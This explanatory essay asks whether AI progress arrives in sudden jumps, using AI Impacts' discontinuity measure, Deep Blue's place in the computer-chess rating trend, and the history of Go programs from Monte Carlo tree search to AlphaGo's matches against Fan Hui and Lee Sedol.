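# Does AI Progress Come in Sudden Jumps? The Case of Computer Go

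## What counts as a sudden jump in AI ability?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Lee was among the best players in the world, and some experts had thought such a win was years away. People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) improves in sudden jumps have cited the match ever since.

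In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Programs had played the game for decades before 2016, mostly badly, so we can compare AlphaGo's strength with the record of earlier programs. Whether AlphaGo broke from that record is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted the result.

### Measuring a jump in years

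"Sudden" means little until someone says what the comparison is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, compares each advance with the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and expresses its size as the number of years by which the advance came early:

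size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous value

In a hypothetical example, a program's score on a test has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 300. Two years later, a new program scores 500. The 200-point gain equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, but it took two years, so the discontinuity is 18 years.

Because of the subtraction at the end, the measure leaves out jumps that only catch up with the old trend, which AI Impacts (2019) explicitly excludes. Suppose the score had stayed at 300 for 20 years and then risen to 500 overnight. The result would be zero, because the new program would only have reached the level the old trend predicted. Anyone watching would still call the jump sudden, so the measure is narrower than the everyday word.

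AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of less than ten years of progress. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten but less than a hundred years, and large if it is a hundred years or more.

Calculating the past rate of progress takes judgment. A researcher picks a stretch of the data that seems to have one shape, straight or exponential, takes the average progress between its first and last points, and reconsiders the choice as each new point comes in. This choice can greatly change how large a jump appears. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the example of the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising, and the Great Eastern was only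 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Growth can become extremely fast while still following such a curve. World economic output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, according to *will ai undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong.

When data are sparse or noisy, a new point can land far from the best-guess trend line without being very surprising. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the advance clearly departed from an established trend, which is a subjective judgement. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more that the project measured, 20 were robust.

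### Level, pace, milestones and surprise

A discontinuity in this sense is a jump in level. A single advance lands far above the old line, whatever happens afterwards.

The line can also become steeper and stay steeper, which is a change of pace. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it compared the records with a straight line through the whole history. Sometimes a jump in level and a change of pace happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the yearly gain went from 16 miles per hour to 129. The distinction matters most for forecasting, because the old rate may still be a decent guide to next year after a one-off jump in level but is badly wrong after a change of pace.

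A milestone is an event that either has or hasn't happened, such as a program beating the world champion. We can date it, but it doesn't measure how much the program improved. A program that gains a little every year will eventually overtake the champion, and newspapers will report the win whether or not the program's rate of progress has changed.

Whether an advance surprises someone depends on what they knew, which trend they had in mind and whether they were paying attention. A better question for judging forecasts is whether the evidence available beforehand would have supported a good forecast. An advance can be predictable or unpredictable in this sense whether or not the level of performance jumped, and technologies that AI Impacts studied can illustrate all four combinations.

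| | Evidence supported a forecast | Hard to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Jump in level** | Intercontinental missile, 1957: about 500 years ahead in speed of weapons across the Atlantic | High-temperature superconductor, 1987: 140 years ahead |
| **No jump of ten years or more** | Ratings of the best chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Land speed records: a sharp change of pace |

The missile shows that a very large jump can be foreseeable. Until 1957 the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane, and the previous record in AI Impacts' list was 288 knots. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, so it must reach a certain speed to cover a given distance. Grace puts that speed at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who had seen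 rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump by working out when rockets would reach the necessary speed.

A forecaster who trusted the standard theory in 1985 would have had no reason to expect the next two years' advances in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature. Physicists understood that theory, which dates from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at around that limit, and the next year a related material did so at over 90 kelvin. The first discovery was the greater theoretical surprise, but AI Impacts calculates that it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, and the follow-up was a much larger jump.

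Land speed is the least certain entry in the table. Splitting its history into several shorter trends turns four of the records into discontinuities of 12 to 25 years. The columns are also less certain than the rows, because AI Impacts measured how far each advance departed from its trend and did not score forecasts.

### Elo points and Go stones

For Go, the quantity to plot is playing strength, and two scales for it are in common use. One is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. It converts the difference between two players' ratings, D, into the score that the first player should expect:

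expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Draws are rare in Go, so the expected score is close to the chance of winning. Equal players (D = 0) each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A rating such as 2,500 is meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players in the same group, so ratings from separate groups aren't comparable.

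The other scale is much older and is based on handicaps. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and work down through the learner grades to 1 kyu. Advanced amateurs are ranked from 1 dan up to 7 dan, and professionals have their own dan grades, from 1 to 9. When players of different strength meet, the weaker one may take a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game begins. Among amateurs, one rank corresponds to roughly one stone, so a 3-dan player who gives a 1-dan player two stones should win about half the time. Professional grades are much closer together, with no more than two or three stones between the lowest and the highest.

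Handicap games made it possible to rank programs long before any could challenge a strong human on equal terms. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan, and 11 ranks below 6 dan is 6 kyu. One trainee won and two lost, which puts Handtalk near 6 kyu.

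A stone has no fixed value in Elo points, because strong players waste less of an advantage. The European Go Federation (EGF) spaces amateur ranks 100 points apart on its own rating scale and gives a formula for expected scores. Under that formula, the odds in the stronger player's favour are [(3,300 − W) / (3,300 − S)]^7, where W and S are the weaker and stronger players' ratings. Converted to Elo, one rank is worth about 39 points at 20 kyu, 90 at 2 kyu and 187 at 6 dan.

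The federation has used this formula since 2021. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016), François Labelle compared the older formula with the federation's game results from 2006 to 2015 and judged that its curve rose too gently. Labelle also collected other estimates, which range from about 50 points per stone on one popular server to 302 for professionals, though Labelle admits that the professional figure is a bold extrapolation. Handicap games give a more direct check. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (2016) looked at the cutoffs where a small difference in the players' ranks adds one more stone, and found that the third stone cut White's chance of winning by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Starting from a 50% chance, that drop is worth very roughly 150 to 240 Elo.

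The choice of rating scale can decide whether a discontinuity exists. A hypothetical program might start at 20 kyu and gain exactly one rank a year until it reaches 1 dan 20 years later. The next year it gains six ranks and reaches 7 dan, about the level of a new professional. Measured in ranks, that is six years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of five years, which is too small for AI Impacts to record. Measured in Elo with the federation's formula, the program gained about 1,190 points in the first 20 years, or 60 a year, and then about 840 in the next year. That is 14 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 13 years, which is large enough to record.

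Gaps in the record can be just as misleading. Hiroshi Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the top Elo ratings from CGOS, a server where Go programs play one another. Yamashita described slow progress on the full-size board up to 2012 and then a "big jump" in 2016, with the arrival of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can show that programs were much stronger after the gap than before it, but not that they improved all at once.

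The two scales also give different impressions of how far programs have surpassed people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, was over 600 Elo points above the top human when it examined 512 continuations per move. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point gap gives the human about a 3% chance of winning an even game. In July 2026 KataGo played Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, who received a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points of territory according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game and won the next two, as Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported. A two-stone handicap sounds like a smaller gap than a 3% chance of winning, but at Labelle's figure for professionals two stones are worth about 600 Elo, so the two gaps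 may be much the same. Three games are weak evidence, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move while Shin had five hours a game.

Thinking time matters because it affects compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a program. More compute usually makes a program stronger. In the 2022 estimates, KataGo gained roughly 240 Elo points with each doubling of its search between 8 and 512 continuations per move. A chart of strength by year therefore combines the effects of better methods and faster or more plentiful hardware. AI Impacts summarised data up to 2013 on chess programs and several other kinds of software, and estimated that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. A developer who suddenly spends far more on compute than anyone before can rise well above the previous trend without a new idea.

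## Did Deep Blue's victory break the trend in computer chess?

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. No computer had ever won a match against a reigning champion under standard time limits. IBM had put far more compute into chess than anyone before, so if spending can lift a program above the trend, Deep Blue should have been above it. It was, but by less than one might expect from the match's fame. Deep Blue was probably a few years ahead of the trend in earlier chess machines, and eight or nine years ahead of programs on ordinary computers.

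### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The program adjusts the total for factors such as how safe the king is and how freely the pieces can move. It then works backwards from the furthest positions, assuming that each side will pick its best move, and plays the move with the best result.

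Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because the possible positions multiply with each move. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player always has 10 moves to choose from, so four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. Real chess positions usually offer 30 to 40 moves.

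Alpha-beta search lets programs skip much of this work. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move would lose its queen to one of the opponent's replies. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies. Even so, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. Later programs brought the factor below two by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of missing something.

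In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories (not the Thompson of the 2022 study) measured how much the extra depth improved play. He had copies of the program Belle play one another while searching to different depths, and each additional ply added about 200 rating points. The gains tapered off beyond eight plies, which suggested that faster hardware might soon stop helping. But Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, three engineers then building Deep Blue, reported in *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995) that no such tapering had appeared when faster machines arrived.

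### The rating trend

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the compute the programs used grew by 38% a year. Across the 31 programs with both ratings and compute figures, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The Deep Blue team had used a similar estimate when planning its hardware, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

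The fit is good, but individual programs typically fall about 180 points above or below the line, which is nearly five years of progress at the average rate. The fit is therefore decent evidence against a jump worth several decades, but a jump of a few years could easily be undetectable in the scatter.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses a more regular record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard computers, which it upgrades from time to time, and publishes their ratings. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating on this list never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once. The only jump that AI Impacts noted came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress.

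Part of that jump came from the association's new computers. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the new machines had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and that the average program on the list gained 120 points. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also jumped when it appeared, although their hardware hadn't changed. Their jumps were roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one, so the new program and the new machines both seem to have contributed. From 1985 to 2007 the Swedish list had climbed fairly smoothly, at about 50 points a year.

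### Where Deep Blue falls

The Swedish list doesn't include Deep Blue, so it can't show whether the machine broke the trend. The association tests software on ordinary computers, and Deep Blue was a one-off machine with 480 special chess chips. There are two rough ways to compare it with the trend anyway.

One way to check whether Deep Blue broke the trend is to compare it with its predecessors, measuring each against Kasparov. In October 1989 Kasparov, rated about 350 points higher, easily beat Deep Thought, a machine that Hsu and Campbell had helped to build before they joined IBM. Deep Blue's 58% score in 1997 corresponds to a lead of about 60 points over Kasparov, so the machines had gained roughly 410 points in seven and a half years. Against a trend of 50 points a year, that would be a discontinuity of less than one year, and against 37.6 points a year, about three years.

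A later starting point gives a bigger jump. Hsu and colleagues put the next machine, Deep Thought 2, about 200 points below Kasparov in 1995. Measured from there, Deep Blue was three to five years ahead of trend. Six games are also a very small sample, and if Deep Blue was unlucky and was really 200 points stronger than its result showed, its lead would grow by another four or five years. The lead reaches ten years only if we combine the later starting point, the slower trend and the full allowance for luck.

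Deep Blue's lead can also be measured by how long ordinary computers took to catch up. Programs on the Swedish list reached Kasparov's level in 2005 or 2006, eight or nine years after Deep Blue. That lead is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but much of it reflects what IBM was willing to spend. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and has fallen since.

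### Winning a match and overtaking the best rating

When computers overtook people at chess depends on the test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2,851. The starting point is a 1957 program rated about 800, the level of a beginner. By this count computers took 49 years to cross the human range, or 40 years if the 1997 match marks the end.

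Neither end is exact. The figure of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source for it. The Swedish ratings at the other end come from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

A match is also only a handful of games against one person, while a reliable rating needs many games against many opponents. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the full 1996 version of the machine played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. That isn't nearly enough to show that it was stronger than Kasparov in general.

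Top players also continued to draw matches against computers after 1997. Regan lists a 4–4 draw between Vladimir Kramnik and Deep Fritz in 2002, and a 3–3 draw between Kasparov and Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz 4–2 in 2006, the year of the rating crossover. These results suggest that the best humans and the best available machines were close in strength for several years, although they don't show how Deep Blue would have done, because these were different programs on different hardware.

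### How much came from better software?

The 88% figure includes some of the effect of better software, so it doesn't show that a forecaster could follow chip speeds alone. Software improved over the same decades as hardware, and a statistical fit between ratings and compute attributes to compute any software gains that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra compute.

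Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could search, to imitate older computers. He estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. His more careful follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used recorded Stockfish speeds on old processors and moved the date to 1997. PC programs of the period didn't reach that level until about 2006. Better software could therefore have brought PCs to Kasparov's level about nine years earlier, and IBM would not have needed a supercomputer if it had had the software of 2016.

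The benefit of extra compute also varied widely over the range that Hippke tested. Halving the number of positions Stockfish searched per move lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points when it started from 17.5 million positions, but by 335 points when it started from 8,500. A figure such as 242 points per tenfold increase in compute is an average over programs and periods, and may be far off for any one program.

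Hippke also tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), giving Stockfish 3, from 2013, eight times its usual compute. That is about the difference between a good PC of 2013 and one of 2021. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. With its usual compute, it trailed Stockfish 13 by 379 points on a public rating list and by 631 points when versions of Stockfish played only one another. Hardware therefore accounted for 30 to 50% of the improvement and software for the rest. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times its usual compute to match Stockfish 13. All of the games were very fast, and Hippke did not test whether the split holds at tournament speed.

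A comparison of two versions of another program, Crafty, described in brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, suggests instead that hardware contributed more than software. On the same hardware, the newer version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hardware had become about 1,000 times faster, which should have added about 800 points, so software accounted for only a third of the total gain. But the 800 points were calculated by assuming 80 points for every doubling of speed, and Hippke's results show that the gain from a doubling varies widely. Grace, using several rating lists, thought the data were consistent with hardware supplying about half of all progress, and described the estimates as very noisy.

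There may be no single right answer to how much chess software has improved. Christiano (2021) points out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that some new software is better at any speed, while some is better only because its programmers designed it for faster machines. In his hypothetical example, a new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to win. The first test suggests a hundredfold improvement in software, and the second a ten-thousandfold one. Regan mentions a real match of the second kind, in which a modern program on a smartphone trounced a program from ten years earlier running on hardware 50 times faster.

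With Deep Blue, IBM used hardware to reach a level of play that better software would later reach on a PC. Its engineers made real advances in search and evaluation, but Campbell and colleagues describe a design that relied on many ideas from earlier chess programs. Deep Blue had no single new method that could have surprised a well-informed observer in 1997.

### What was predictable?

Early forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. In a November 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He wrote the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The prediction was wrong by 30 years. The first program that could play a complete game on a computer appeared around the time of the speech, and Hsu and colleagues note that computers were still playing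 like beginners in early 1966.

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, erred in the other direction by underestimating how far chess programs would improve. In 1968 he bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7, 3½ to 1½, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. JewAge's *David Levy* reproduces a 1973 passage in which he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

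The first of those two forecasts was barely right. Regan's list of matches shows Deep Thought beating Levy 4–0 in 1989, the year after the extended bet would have ended. The second forecast failed in 1997. Levy had doubted that a machine would become champion because of the "lack of conceptual progress" in more than two decades. That may have described the field fairly, but programs could improve a great deal just by searching faster.

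By 1990 researchers had a long record of ratings and several experiments on search depth, but they still disagreed about how much deeper search would improve chess programs. Regan contrasts two papers from that year. In one, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. In the other, the Deep Thought team projected that searching 14 or 15 plies deep would give a rating of 3,400. Murray Campbell, later one of Deep Blue's designers, co-wrote both. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in three minutes, and its strength fell between the two projections.

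The most useful forecast was the engineers' own plan. Hsu and colleagues started from the 350-point gap of 1989 and added 200 points because Kasparov had studied the machine's games. Each extra ply was worth about 200 points, so closing the 550-point gap would take three more. Each ply required six times the speed, so the new machine had to be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast as Deep Thought, which searched 700,000 positions a second. That made the target about 150 million positions a second. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million on its longer searches.

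That is impressively close, but the target depended heavily on how much the team assumed speed was worth. At 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, the team's other planning figure, closing the same gap would have required searching nearly 400 million positions a second. The engineers were also too optimistic about smaller machines. In 1995 they thought a system with eight of the new chips might match an unprepared Kasparov. The following February, a version with 216 chips lost to him by four points to two.

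The rating trend gives a similarly precise forecast. In October 1989, someone who assumed a gap of 350 to 550 points and progress of 37.6 to 50 points a year would have predicted parity with Kasparov between late 1996 and 2004. Those rates come from later studies, so this is partly hindsight, but a rate of about 40 points a year was already visible in data that the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles published in 1994. A careful forecaster could have predicted the right decade, but predicting the year would also have required knowing how much IBM would spend and how soon its chips would work.

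The match result was much harder to predict. Between the two matches, IBM more than doubled the number of chips and expanded the evaluation from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, partly to fix weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. The search speed rose from 50–100 million positions a second to an average of 126 million. At Thompson and colleagues' rate, the extra speed would have added only about 25 to 100 Elo points, but the change in the match score was equivalent to about 180. The better evaluation may explain the rest, or Deep Blue may have been lucky.

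Regan also estimated the quality of Deep Blue's moves by comparing them with the choices of a stronger program. The estimates were 2,915 for the match it lost and 2,850 for the match it won, each with a margin of error of about 200 points. We can't tell from this whether Deep Blue played better in 1997. Even someone who knew its exact strength would have had trouble predicting the winner of a six-game match between two players this close.

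## How did Go programs get from beginner level to beating the champion?

Deep Blue combined deep search with a scoring formula that its engineers had refined for years. Go programmers tried the same approach for decades, with poor results. Programs reached strong amateur level only after 2006, when a new kind of search removed the need for a scoring formula. They reached professional level in 2015, when DeepMind combined that search with neural networks trained to evaluate moves and positions.

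### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from and a Go player about 250, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo. Looking four moves ahead, two by each player, therefore means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

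Scoring those positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, so a program has to predict which groups of stones will survive and how much territory they will surround. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, so one extra stone can determine whether a large group survives and who wins the game. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) note in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that many researchers had concluded that no program could represent or learn a good scoring function for Go.

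Progress was slow from the start. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Albert Zobrist wrote what was probably the first Go program in 1968, and it could just beat a beginner. A 1973 program by Jon Diamond, probably the first to use alpha-beta search in Go, played at about 20 to 25 kyu. In 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan began annual tournaments with a prize of over $1 million for any program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for winning with handicaps of 11 stones or more.

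Even these results made the programs look better than they were. The programs tended to repeat their mistakes, and anyone who played one often enough could learn to exploit them. According to the match list at computer-go.info, two trainee professionals gave Handtalk a 13-stone handicap in 1995 and lost. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur about ten ranks weaker than the trainees, gave it 20 stones and won. Gailly had studied the program over many games, although the commercial version he played may also have been weaker.

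Faster computers didn't help Go programs much either from about 2000 to 2006, even though processors doubled in power every two years, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use the extra power to look further ahead, but this helped Go programs less because they were bad at scoring the positions they found.

### Monte Carlo tree search

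A finished game of Go is much easier to score than an unfinished one, so a program can judge a position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting how often each side wins. Each of these quick games is called a rollout. By 2003 programmers had tried this, but it produced only weak amateur play. Rollouts can overrate a move that one good reply would refute, because random play rarely finds that reply.

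In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the French author of the program Crazy Stone, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published methods that fixed this by remembering the results and using them to decide what to try next. Coulom called the approach Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps:

1. Select: start at the current position and follow the tree, choosing at each point a move that has done well so far or that the program has rarely tried.
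2. Expand: on reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position to it.
3. Simulate: play a rollout from the new position to the end of the game.
4. Update: add the result to the records of all the moves that led there.

After thousands of repetitions, the program typically plays the move that it has tried most often.

The selection step has to balance exploring new moves against concentrating on good ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version, called UCT, gives each move a priority, which in a common form is

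priority = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those simulations it won, N is the number of simulations from that position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose it has tried move A 80 times and won 48, and tried move B 20 times and won 10. With c = 0.5, A's priority is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. The program tries B next, although B has won less often. If it loses that simulation, B drops to 0.71 and the program goes back to A.

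The program selects the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's point of view. Once it has found a strong reply, it tries that reply more and more often, and the win rate of the original move falls. More simulations make the win rates more accurate and the tree deeper, and with unlimited simulations the method converges on perfect play. Many processors can also run simulations at the same time. Go programs could therefore at last make good use of faster processors, and of more of them.

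Besides benefiting from more compute, programs improved because programmers used Go knowledge to steer the search and make the rollouts more realistic. Crazy Stone, for instance, used patterns that Coulom had extracted from expert games. These patterns predicted 35% of expert moves. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) originally described Zen, a leading Japanese program, as having almost no Go knowledge, but it was corrected after a reader pointed out how much Zen's programmers had built in.

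### Fast progress, then a plateau

In 2008 MoGo, a French program running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap. The professional estimated its strength at 2 or 3 amateur dan. The same year Crazy Stone, running on a personal computer with eight processor cores, beat a 4-dan professional after receiving eight stones.

Zen climbed quickly on KGS, an online server where people and programs play rated games. It reached 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. In January 2012 it beat the computer scientist John Tromp, a dan-level amateur, 3–1. Just over a year earlier, Tromp had beaten another leading program 4–0.

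An online rank is only a rough guide to strength. One reader of the 2012 blog post argued that Zen mostly played fast games, in which people blunder more than programs do, and guessed that it was about 3 dan by European standards. The author replied that Zen held its 5-dan rank in slower games too, but later accepted that KGS ranks were easier to earn than European ones.

Games against professionals give another measure. This selection from the computer-go.info list shows how much help the programs needed.

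| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 7 stones | Program won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | Program won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 3 stones | Program lost |
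| February 2016 | Zen | Atsushi Ida, 8 dan | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 stones | Program won |
| July 2016 | Zen | Hye-yeon Cho, 9 dan | 2 stones | Program won |
| July 2017 | Zen | Chun-hsun Chou, 9 dan | None | Program won 2–0 |

The handicap fell from nine stones to four in about four years and then hardly changed for the next four. These figures come mostly from single games, and the British Go Association says it isn't clear how seriously the professionals took them. But other results suggest a plateau too. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) also describes a slowdown in the highest ranks that programs achieved on KGS.

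### Networks that predict expert moves

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Training changes the numbers little by little to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. Convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition, detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, and a Go board can be treated as a picture of 19 by 19 points.

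Researchers had tried neural networks in Go since the 1990s, but only small ones. In December 2014 two groups reported much better results with deeper networks. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network that predicted up to 44% of expert moves. Maddison and colleagues, most of them at Google, reached 55% with a 12-layer network, compared with 35 to 39% for some of the strongest Go programs.

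Maddison and colleagues' network could also play, by choosing the move it rated most likely. Without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program. Against Pachi, a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, it won 47% when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts per move and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. When the researchers added search to their network, the combination beat the network alone in 68% of games with 10,000 rollouts per move and 87% with 100,000. These results, which showed that the trained network and search complemented each other, were public more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

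Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook built DarkForest on the same principle, but trained the network to predict the next three moves instead of one (*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, 2015). It was only about two percentage points more accurate than Maddison and colleagues' network, but its best version won 73% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for the earlier network. On the KGS server, DarkForest held a rank of 3 dan without search and 5 dan with Monte Carlo tree search, and the version with search came third in the server's January 2016 tournament. Brundage reports that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range that month, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Progress in computer Go was therefore speeding up again before AlphaGo's first win became public.

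### How AlphaGo worked

The four people who wrote the 2014 Google paper all worked on AlphaGo too. Brundage puts the team at 15 to 20 people, far more than had worked on earlier Go programs.

DeepMind first trained its policy network, which suggested moves, to imitate people, using about 28 million positions from games on KGS by players of 6 to 9 dan. It then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the copy to make it more likely to play the moves it had made in games it won. After a day of this training on 50 GPUs, graphics chips that also run neural networks well, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

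The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which many researchers had thought impossible to learn. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but this failed because neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result. The network memorised the games, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training data (0.37 against 0.19). DeepMind then had the improved policy network play itself and trained the value network on one position from each of 30 million games. This almost closed the gap, with an error of 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training data.

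During play, AlphaGo used both networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. The priority of a move became

priority = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N and n count simulations as before. A move that looks natural to an expert gets early attention, but this advantage shrinks as the program tries it and real results come in. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

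The researchers used the original imitation network for P, although the copy trained by self-play was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger copy focused on a single best move, which left the search fewer options.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. On the company's own Elo scale, the full program running on one machine scored 2,890. Removing the value network lowered its rating by about 470 points, and removing rollouts lowered it by about 710, so the older technique still contributed a great deal. With its networks guiding the search, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first professional match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

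DeepMind still used a lot of hardware. For that first match, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. This version won 77% of its games against the version that ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion. In October 2015 they played five formal games and five faster informal ones. AlphaGo won all five formal games, which decided the match under terms agreed beforehand. Fan won two of the informal games. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016.

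Lee Sedol was a much stronger player than Fan, but AlphaGo had improved by the time it played him in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the changes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. DeepMind had made the networks larger and trained them for longer. It had also retrained the value network several times on games the whole program, including its search, played against itself. The new version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

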